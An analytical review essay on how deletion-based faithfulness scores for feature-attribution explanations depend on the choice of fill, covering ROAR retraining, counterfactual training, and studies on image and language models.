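Many researchers distrust deletion scores because removing part of an input may both take away information and give the model an input unlike those it was trained on. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the fall in accuracy doesn't show which of these caused it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) adds that the two tend to go together, since fills that remove more information also push images further from the data.

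Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average color. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent on normal images to 0.5 percent on the altered ones. They then trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, and those reached 63.53 percent. The altered images evidently still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

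Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). For every image in the training and test sets, the researcher computes an explanation and replaces the pixels it ranks highest. The researcher then trains new networks on the altered training images, and the explanation does well if their accuracy on the altered test images is low. Hooker and colleagues removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting to average out variation between training runs.

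Three widely used gradient-based explanation methods seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did no better than choosing pixels at random or using a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Two methods that combine many noisy explanations of the same image did much better than random.

### Retraining measures the data through another model

ROAR makes the test images resemble the training images, but only by replacing the model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the network may not have used those pixels, or other pixels may contain the same information.

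The h_c models show how much this second possibility matters. If we delete x₁ from every record and retrain, the new model can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, even if the original model used only x₁. Accuracy falls only if we delete both inputs. The same is true of conditional deletion, which gives the same results as retraining when every model is optimal. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining how a network chooses between two classes, similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

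For models that select features, Hooker and colleagues recommend removing the inputs the original model ignores before retraining, so that the new model can't start using them. With c = 0, that would mean removing x₂ first. Deleting x₁ would then lower accuracy, as it should in a test of the original model. But they don't apply this correction to deep networks, where it is rarely clear that the model ignores an input.

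They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which had any connection to the outcome. The features and the outcome were

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here z is the signal, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is separate noise for each one. The vectors a and d are fixed, and a is zero for the 12 uninformative features. Hooker and colleagues deleted those 12 first, following the ranking that the worst possible explanation would give. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began deleting the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad explanation a good score.

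I think the example supports the other side at least as well. The shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, so the model has to cancel it by subtracting some features from others. The 12 features contain almost nothing except that noise, so they help cancel it. Least squares gives each of them a weight proportional to −dᵢ(a·d), which is almost never zero. The original model therefore relies on these features, and overwriting them brings the noise back. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features.

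The ranking is still poor, because the original model also needs the informative features. But the fall without retraining does reflect how that model works. In this example, we can't separate the shift in distribution from the model's use of the features, because the model compares noise that normally matches, and the deletion breaks the match.

Retraining also creates problems. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the new model can learn from the pattern of deletions. If the deleted pixels always follow the bird's outline, for instance, the network could recognize the species from the shape of the gray patch. The explanation would then score badly because it marked the bird precisely. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing the explanations changed their ROAR scores, even though smoothing adds no information about the model.

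*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses redundancy by removing some words, retraining the model, removing the words that matter to the new model, and repeating. For the model that returns x₁, this would remove x₁ and then, because the retrained model uses x₂, remove x₂ too. The redundancy would no longer hide the loss of information. However, the second explanation describes a different model from the one we set out to understand.

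### With one fixed model, the removal caused the fall

Hase and colleagues reject the claim that the cause of a fall in the output is ambiguous. The same trained model receives two inputs that differ only in the replaced features, so the replacement caused the change in the output. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

This seems right to me, because the 63 points between 0.5 and 63.53 percent are a difference between networks, not the part of the original network's fall caused by unfamiliar images. If a faulty camera turned 90 percent of its pixels gray, anyone using the original network would get 0.5 percent accuracy.

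The reply shows that replacing the features caused the fall, which is less than a critic of ROAR might want. Every replacement removes one value and inserts another. With c = 10, replacing x₁ with a zero lowers the output by 11, and no calculation can divide that drop between removing the 1 and inserting the 0. The drop measures how this model responds to this replacement. To call it the importance of x₁, we also need an argument for why this replacement is the right one.

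### The social misalignment objection

Hase and colleagues reject Hooker and colleagues' argument, but they still think it is a mistake to test models on unfamiliar inputs, because of what people take an explanation to mean. They borrow this idea from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which argues that an explanation can be accurate about a model and still mislead people about how it behaves. An explanation is *socially misaligned* if people expect one kind of information from it and get another. For example, people may assume that a list of words led to a decision when the system chose the words after making the decision.

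According to Hase and colleagues, people expect a feature's importance to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike the training data, the model's output depends instead on the random numbers used to start training (the *random seed*) and on the tendencies built into the model by its design and training settings (its *prior*). A score based on such outputs therefore partly measures the effects of the seed and the prior, which nobody intended to measure.

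Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative, using a dictionary of words with known sentiment. The analyst deletes a word by replacing it with a mask token. Since each input is a single word, every deletion produces the same input, a lone mask token. That token never appeared in the dictionary, so the model never learned how to handle it.

Suppose two such models differ only in their random seed, and both give "excellent" a 95 percent chance of being positive. One gives the mask token a 90 percent chance and the other 20 percent. The deletion score for "excellent" is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

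This example is stronger evidence against mask tokens than against marginal removal. If the analyst instead filled the gap with words from the dictionary, half of them positive, a well-trained model's predictions would average about 50 percent, and the score would be about 0.45 for both seeds. Marginal and conditional removal give the same score here because there is only one feature.

With two features, the objection also applies to marginal removal. Suppose we use gradient descent to train the linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on the earlier data, where the two inputs always match. Because the inputs are equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount. Training makes the weights add up to 1, but the difference between them keeps its initial value, which depends on the random seed.

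| Starting weights | Final weights | Marginal deletion scores | Conditional deletion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.35, 0.15) | (0, 0) |
| (−0.1, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.15, 0.35) | (0, 0) |

The seed alone determines which input gets 70 percent of the credit. The prior can determine the split instead. If we add a small penalty on the squared weights, both weights end up close to 0.5 and each input gets a marginal score of about 0.25, but the data don't support this split over others either.

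### The seed's effects belong to the model

Someone who wants explanations to be true to the model can accept all of this and still report the marginal scores, because the final weights are part of the model however they got there. Suppose the hospital with the duplicated test result uses one of these two models and calls a patient positive if the output is above 0.5. When the copying breaks, a positive patient's output becomes 0.7 in one model and 0.3 in the other. The hospital would want to know that the random seed then determines whether the patient gets a diagnosis.

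Random seeds also affect predictions on ordinary inputs, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge. If a borderline applicant gets a loan under one seed but not another, accurate explanations of the two decisions should reflect the difference. So the seed's influence alone doesn't make an explanation wrong. Their objection is stronger if it is about how much the seed matters, because real data limit how far models can differ on ordinary inputs but may not limit this at all on other inputs.

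Its force then depends on what readers expect. Hase and colleagues suggest what a typical reader would think but don't survey anyone. *Explaining by Removing* offers some indirect evidence from psychology. When people imagine how a bad event could have turned out differently, they tend to replace something surprising with something more normal. The paper draws a parallel with conditional removal, which also favors likely alternatives. But those findings concern how people explain events, and a software engineer tracing a fault may expect something else.

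Clear labeling would remove much of the misalignment. If a report said that a score measures how this program responds when the second field contains other values from the database, readers would not mistake the score for a description of what the model learned about patients. Labeling is a weaker defense of the mask token. The token's effect is a fact about the model, but few people can use that fact if no user will ever enter the token.

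Some responses to incomplete inputs disappear when the model receives the whole input. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) trained image classifiers to react to the color of the floor only when part of the image was hidden. A deletion test on partly hidden images could correctly detect this reaction and still mislead readers about what determines the classifiers' predictions on full images.

### Training the model to expect missing features

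Hase and colleagues' solution is *counterfactual training*. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps the correct label but has most of its words removed at random. The model is therefore trained on the kind of incomplete input used to test explanations. This training reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Unlike ROAR, the method lets researchers test explanations of the same model that makes the predictions, provided that people use the newly trained version.

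Counterfactual training also changes what the deletion score means. *Explaining by Removing* proves that if a model learns perfectly from examples with randomly missing features, its output for an incomplete input equals the conditional average. In the dictionary example, the mask token would get the overall share of positive words. In the example with two matching inputs, the model would learn to return 1 when x₁ is missing and x₂ is 1, so deleting x₁ would have no effect. Counterfactual training thus deals with social misalignment largely by turning mask deletion into conditional deletion, so a feature the model uses can again score zero.

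This may help explain why deletion scores were often lower after counterfactual training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, the best explanations from a random search lowered the standard model's confidence by 55.8 points and the counterfactually trained model's by 31.6. Hase and colleagues interpret this to mean that unfamiliar inputs make it too easy to push a model's confidence to an extreme. But a model trained to answer with words missing should also lose less confidence when words are deleted, so we can't tell from the lower score how much of the original 55.8 points was an artifact.

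An auditor also cannot use this solution on a lender's existing model, because retraining it would produce a different model. The auditor has to choose a fill and limit the conclusion to what that fill supports.

### Matching the score to the question

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of important features is ambiguous by itself. It can mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to support it, and anyone testing the list has to justify one reading by how people will use it. The table applies this distinction to deletion scores, assuming the analyst can calculate conditional averages exactly.

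| Question | Fitting removal | What a high score supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does this model respond if these fields hold other values from the data? | Marginal fill | The model uses at least one of these fields, and changing them lowers its output on average | That such combinations occur, or that changing the real features would have the same effect |
| What happens if these fields take one particular value, such as a fault code or a qualifying applicant's figures? | That value | This replacement lowers the output | That other replacements would do the same, or that the score is the feature's share of the decision |
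| What do these features reveal about the output that the others don't? | Conditional fill | The model uses at least one of them, and the remaining features can't fully replace their information | Which of the removed features the model uses, or that features with low scores are unused |
| Could a new model do the task without these features? | Removal from all records, then retraining | The new model couldn't recover the lost information from what remained | That the original model relied on these features |
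| How does this model respond to a mask token? | Mask token, without special training | The model's output falls when it receives the token | That the model learned from data to rely on the hidden word |

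## How much measured scores depend on the choice of fill

The choice of removal would matter little in practice if real models gave similar scores under all of them. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2021 on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models then in wide use. They trained each model with ten random seeds on two tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words and measured how often the models were still right. The same words disappeared each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the fill. They compared five:

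- putting a mask token in place of each word
- attention masking, which leaves the words in place but stops the model from reading them
- cutting the words out and closing the gaps
- replacing each word's internal vector with zeros
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gaps

Mask tokens and attention masking preserved the most accuracy. Zero vectors scored up to 10.45 points lower than mask tokens for BERT on film reviews. Estimated conditional removal was often more than 10 points below the best method.

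That is surprising, because if a classifier has learned the true probabilities and the suggested words come from the right distribution, this average gives the best possible predictions from the remaining words. The suggested words, the classifier or both must have been far from ideal. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text is to the model, but it is an imperfect sign, because a sentence with "great" in place of "terrible" is fluent and ordinary, and the model will still get the original label wrong.

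Counterfactual training, which adds examples with most of their words missing, raised BERT's accuracy on incomplete sentence pairs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between fills. Someone who wants explanations true to the data can conclude that these differences were artifacts of inputs the models had never seen. Someone auditing one of the original models can still treat them as real properties of that model.

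The training also changed the scores of explanations. Hase and colleagues' deletion score, *comprehensiveness*, is the average fall in the model's confidence described earlier, so a higher score is better. For a random search, which tries many sets of words and keeps the best, comprehensiveness fell by 24.16 points on BoolQ and by 2.7 points on the sentence pairs.

The ranking of methods changed less than the scores did. A more systematic search had the highest comprehensiveness in nine of the ten comparisons, which included five with each kind of model, but it had an advantage because it searches directly for the words that maximize that score. On BoolQ, however, LIME scored 3.8 points below random search with the standard models and 4.6 points above it after counterfactual training. Each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so this reversal could partly reflect chance.

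### Eleven ways to fill a photograph

Image researchers usually measure deletion by replacing pixels in order of importance, recording the model's output after each step and taking the area under the resulting curve. A low area is good. The *insertion* score starts from a completely filled image and restores the most important pixels first, so a high area is good. Sarpong and Commey point out that neither score needs a human to mark the correct answer, but both depend on the fill.

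*Back to the Baseline* measures how much. The study applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet, and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 photographs. It repeated this with 11 fills of four kinds:

- random noise
- a single value, such as zero, the mean or the median
- a local average or a shuffling of pixels
- altered versions of the image that keep part of its frequency content

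The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, and the same happened with a vision transformer, which has a different network design. A researcher could therefore favor one method by choosing the fill, as Ju and colleagues had deliberately done with three methods.

An earlier proposal, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, had given steadier rankings in tests with six methods. *Back to the Baseline* tried this with 12 methods and 10 fills, and the rankings still changed with the fill. The study attributes the earlier success to a narrow choice of fills, none of which removed much information.

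The deletion score's winner changes with the fill, even for the same network and photographs. If faithfulness is a single property, this makes the score ill-defined. Each ranking can also be read as a correct answer about one substitution, such as turning pixels black. Neither interpretation applies directly to marginal or conditional removal, because none of the four fills draws pixels from other photographs or samples them from a model of the photograph being explained. Supporters of either kind of removal could reasonably call most of these fills artificial.

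### The ranking can change even for a linear model

*Back to the Baseline* also proves that the problem can arise even in a linear model, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Replacing pixel i with zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, so ranking pixels by that product gives the best possible deletion score. Several popular methods produce this ranking for a linear model, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the actual one. Saliency, which ranks pixels by the weight wᵢ alone, can give a different order and a worse score.

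The proof's next case is a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel. The noise averages 1/2, so the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the pixel's value. The paper concludes that Saliency is the best method under this fill, but it has the sign wrong. Adding a positive amount to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. A low area under the curve therefore requires deleting the pixels with the smallest weights first, the reverse of Saliency's order.

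The broader conclusion still holds after the correction, because one fill favors a ranking by wᵢxᵢ and the other favors a ranking by weight alone. A three-pixel example shows this, and marginal fill adds a third ranking. The model is f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, and the last three columns give the average fall in the output when we delete one pixel.

| Pixel | Value | Average in the data | Zero fill | Marginal fill | Added noise |
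|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| x₂ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The best ranking starts with x₂ under zero fill, x₁ under marginal fill and x₃ under added noise. If the noise were centered on zero, the average output would never change and every ranking would tie. Adding noise is an odd way to remove a pixel, since the new value is the original plus the noise.

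This is good evidence that different fills measure different things. A linear model cannot behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, but its rankings still disagree because turning a pixel black, giving it a typical value and brightening it are three different changes. Keeping the inputs realistic would not make a deep network's rankings agree either, unless it also determined which change to measure.

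### Why insertion looks more stable

Insertion rankings on the ResNet50 changed much less with the fill, across 14,000 explanations. *Back to the Baseline* argues that this stability is misleading as evidence that insertion is the better score. The study measured how unfamiliar each partly filled image was by its distance from the nearest training image, using the network's internal representation rather than the raw pixels. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. Most of the deletion score came from images much closer to it.

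Part of this contrast follows from how the scores work. A deletion curve starts at the output for the intact photograph and falls, so most of the area under it comes from the first steps, when few pixels have changed. Insertion starts from an image with no original pixels. The study's explanation for the stable insertion rankings is that insertion gives a high score to any method that quickly makes the image recognizable to the network, whichever fill it started from. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it separately. The insertion rankings for the vision transformer also changed somewhat.

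A stable ranking based mostly on images that never occur is of little use to someone who wants explanations true to the data. Someone who wants them true to the model could still use insertion to learn which pixels the network needs to recover its prediction from a blurred or gray image, but they would have to show that anyone needs this information.

### Removing information without making strange images

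*Back to the Baseline* holds that a fill should remove the information in the pixels without making the image too unfamiliar. To measure how well a fill removed information, the study recorded how far the network's raw outputs fell as the fill spread over the image. The finding mentioned earlier, that the two requirements conflict, is based on this measurement. Most of the standard fills were not neutral, since the network usually still predicted some class with confidence when a fill covered the whole image.

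The two measures may overlap, because the outputs can also fall when a network fails to recognize information that is still there. In Sara Hooker and colleagues' experiment, new networks could classify images that the original one could not. The study may therefore count some unfamiliarity a second time, as removed information.

Filling the removed region with realistic content from a generative model does not always meet both requirements. In the study's example, a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, so a good explanation ranks the snow first. Because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter scene, the generative model replaces the snow with more snow. The network's output barely falls, and the correct explanation gets a bad score.

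Conditional deletion gave the same result for two matching inputs, which suggests that better generative models won't solve the problem. Any fill that removes the information must create a record in which the two inputs differ. When features are redundant, no fill can both remove the information and keep the record realistic, so an analyst has to decide which matters more. *Back to the Baseline* prioritizes removal and concludes that a fill should not depend on the image being explained, though it leaves open the possibility of more reliable conditional fills.

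The paper also proposes its own fill, made separately for each network. An optimization procedure generates an image for which the network's last hidden layer outputs zeros. This fill balanced the two measures better than the standard ones did. Some of that advantage is built in, because a fully filled image produces no evidence for any class. The generated images differed greatly among nine networks, which is consistent with the idea that what counts as empty depends on the model. Because the fills differ, deletion scores for two networks would no longer measure the effect of the same substitution.

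### Studies in which the ranking held

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports more stable results. It introduces Ra-NEM, a method that trains a second network to produce rankings with the best possible insertion and deletion scores. The paper compares Ra-NEM on the ConvNeXt network with Integrated Gradients and RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image. The figures are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better.

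| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The scores change with the fill, but the methods stay in the same order across all three fills. Ra-NEM always ranks first, but it was trained to do well with these same fills, so only the order of RISE and Integrated Gradients is evidence of stability. If the order of those two were random for each fill, it would still be the same across all three a quarter of the time. RISE's lead also shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur, so a fourth fill could plausibly reverse it.

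*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, falls between these results. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two best deletion scores under every fill, but their order depended on the fill. The study then used attention masking for its remaining tests, as the most principled way to remove part of a scan. With that choice, Grad-CAM had the best deletion and insertion areas among methods that explain a particular class. Among the other methods, Grad-SAM had the best deletion area and HiResCAM the best insertion area, though the differences were generally smaller. A hospital could use these results to rule out poor methods without settling the dispute, but it would have to settle it to choose the single best method.

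Another check is to redraw the fill's values from the same source. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) deleted points from 30 sales histories and compared the change in the forecast with the change from deleting points in random order. Over five draws of the background values, the gap between the two ranged from 0.216 to 0.263, and the explanation clearly beat random order every time, so the result did not depend on one lucky draw. Redrawing cannot show what would happen with values from a different source, which is what the two camps disagree about.

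### Language models and random explanations

Raw deletion scores have another weakness, which is that removing almost any words may damage a prediction. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random choices of the same size. They keep the 20 percent of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that an explanation ranks highest and remove the rest, so their test measures sufficiency. The share of the prediction that survives is

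$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

Here, s is the model's score for its original prediction. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of tokens and report the *win rate*, the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats.

They removed tokens either by deleting them and closing the gaps or by replacing them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding tokens that strongly suggest a particular answer. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 chance of being positive and an empty text 0.50. When only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, deletion gives a score of 0.72, which preserves 79 percent of the original rise above the empty text's score. Replacement turns the text into "gorgeous a seductive an" and gives 0.61, which preserves only 39 percent. Replacement also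 lowers the win rate from 92 to 68 percent.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 texts for each. They explained the predictions in two ways, by the model's attention to each token and by its gradient, a measure of how sensitive the output is to each token. These are some of the win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
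|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The first row has the largest gap, 44 percentage points, which is enough to change which explanation scores higher. The gradient explanations for the same model and task scored about 83 percent with both deletion and replacement. Attention scored slightly higher than that with deletion and far lower with replacement. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that this is because deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded text, whereas replacement preserves its length.

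The largest gap is atypical, though. Changing the removal method moved the win rate by less than 3 points in half of the 28 attention comparisons, and by more than 10 in only four. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55 percent as positive evidence for an explanation, and five of the 28 comparisons crossed that threshold.

These gaps are also not differences between marginal and conditional removal. Replacement resembles marginal removal because it ignores the words that remain, but it fills each position separately and excludes some words. Basu and Chakraborty call it an in-distribution alternative to deletion, but in "Gorgeous a seductive an" the individual words are ordinary and their combination is not, which is the same objection that Frye and colleagues raise to splicing.

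### Explanations that lose to random ones

Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation *anti-faithful* if its win rate is below 50 percent. When they used deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and explanation method were anti-faithful. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradient explanations, which sometimes picked an opening "a" and ignored the adjectives.

The label is too strong for many of these cases. Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45 and 50 percent, and only two were below 40. The win rate also counts ties as losses. In a five-token sentence, an explanation keeps one token, and a random choice picks the same token a fifth of the time, so a worthless explanation would win about 40 percent of the time instead of 50. This bias shrinks quickly in longer texts, but it means a score slightly below 50 percent is not necessarily worse than chance.

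Ties may also explain a strange result with masks. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced GPT-2's tokens with meaningless placeholders, the win rate for attention on short reviews was about 13 percent, compared with 60 percent when they deleted the tokens. They report that masking produces degenerate outputs in models of this type. If the outputs hardly vary, an explanation can't beat a random one, and a low win rate is little evidence of which tokens the model uses.

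The comparison with random choices is still useful. In a separate test on chains of reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared their method with a conventional comprehensiveness score in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The two disagreed about comprehensiveness in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the conventional score was favorable. In one case the conventional score was 0.95 out of 1, but the explanation beat random choices only 19 percent of the time. A high score may show only that the model needs most of its input.

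Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results from at least two removal methods. When the results agree, they consider the evidence strong. When the results disagree, they treat the gap as uncertainty about the explanation and the two results as bounds. This makes sense if both methods are imperfect measures of one quantity. If the methods measure different quantities, the gap may not reflect any uncertainty. In the earlier h_c model, for example, the three fills gave x₁ very different deletion scores, but each score was exact rather than an estimate of a true value somewhere between them.

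Some methods retrain the model to handle incomplete inputs before testing its explanations, much as Hase and colleagues do. Basu and Chakraborty do not retrain the model, because an auditor needs to know whether explanations are faithful to the model that people actually use.

### Removing the same amount

Scores can also differ because explanations remove different amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two "soft" scores designed to avoid all-or-nothing deletion. Each score treats a word's attribution, a number from 0 to 1, as the probability of keeping the word, and replaces the vectors of the words it drops with zeros. The comprehensiveness version reverses the probabilities, so high-ranking words tend to be removed.

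An explanation that gives every word a high attribution therefore keeps more of the text. On long film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while one method kept only 8 and most others about 20. The random attributions had the second-highest sufficiency score of the eight sets compared, at 0.132. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest, at 0.138, and kept 62 words.

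To correct this, they raise all the attributions for a text to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping one of its m words equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, attributions of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, average 0.6 and keep the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

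With this control, random attributions came last for sufficiency on the same film reviews with both language models tested. For comprehensiveness, averaged over five datasets, random attributions still beat three methods with one model and two with the other. Most methods beat random attributions only when they kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the explanations put the top words in the wrong order.

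Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness with both models, but its lead with one of them depended on BoolQ, where scores were several times higher than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, it would have come fourth of nine. Scores on BoolQ exceeded 1, which means that zeroing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing all of them. Such a score can't be read as the share of the prediction that the removed words supplied.

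Both camps have reason to adopt the control, because neither wants to compare an explanation that keeps 8 words with one that keeps 80. But the control doesn't settle what should replace the missing words. Huang and Chan acknowledge that texts with zeroed vectors may still differ from any naturally occurring text, so someone who objects to unrealistic inputs would also object to the corrected scores.
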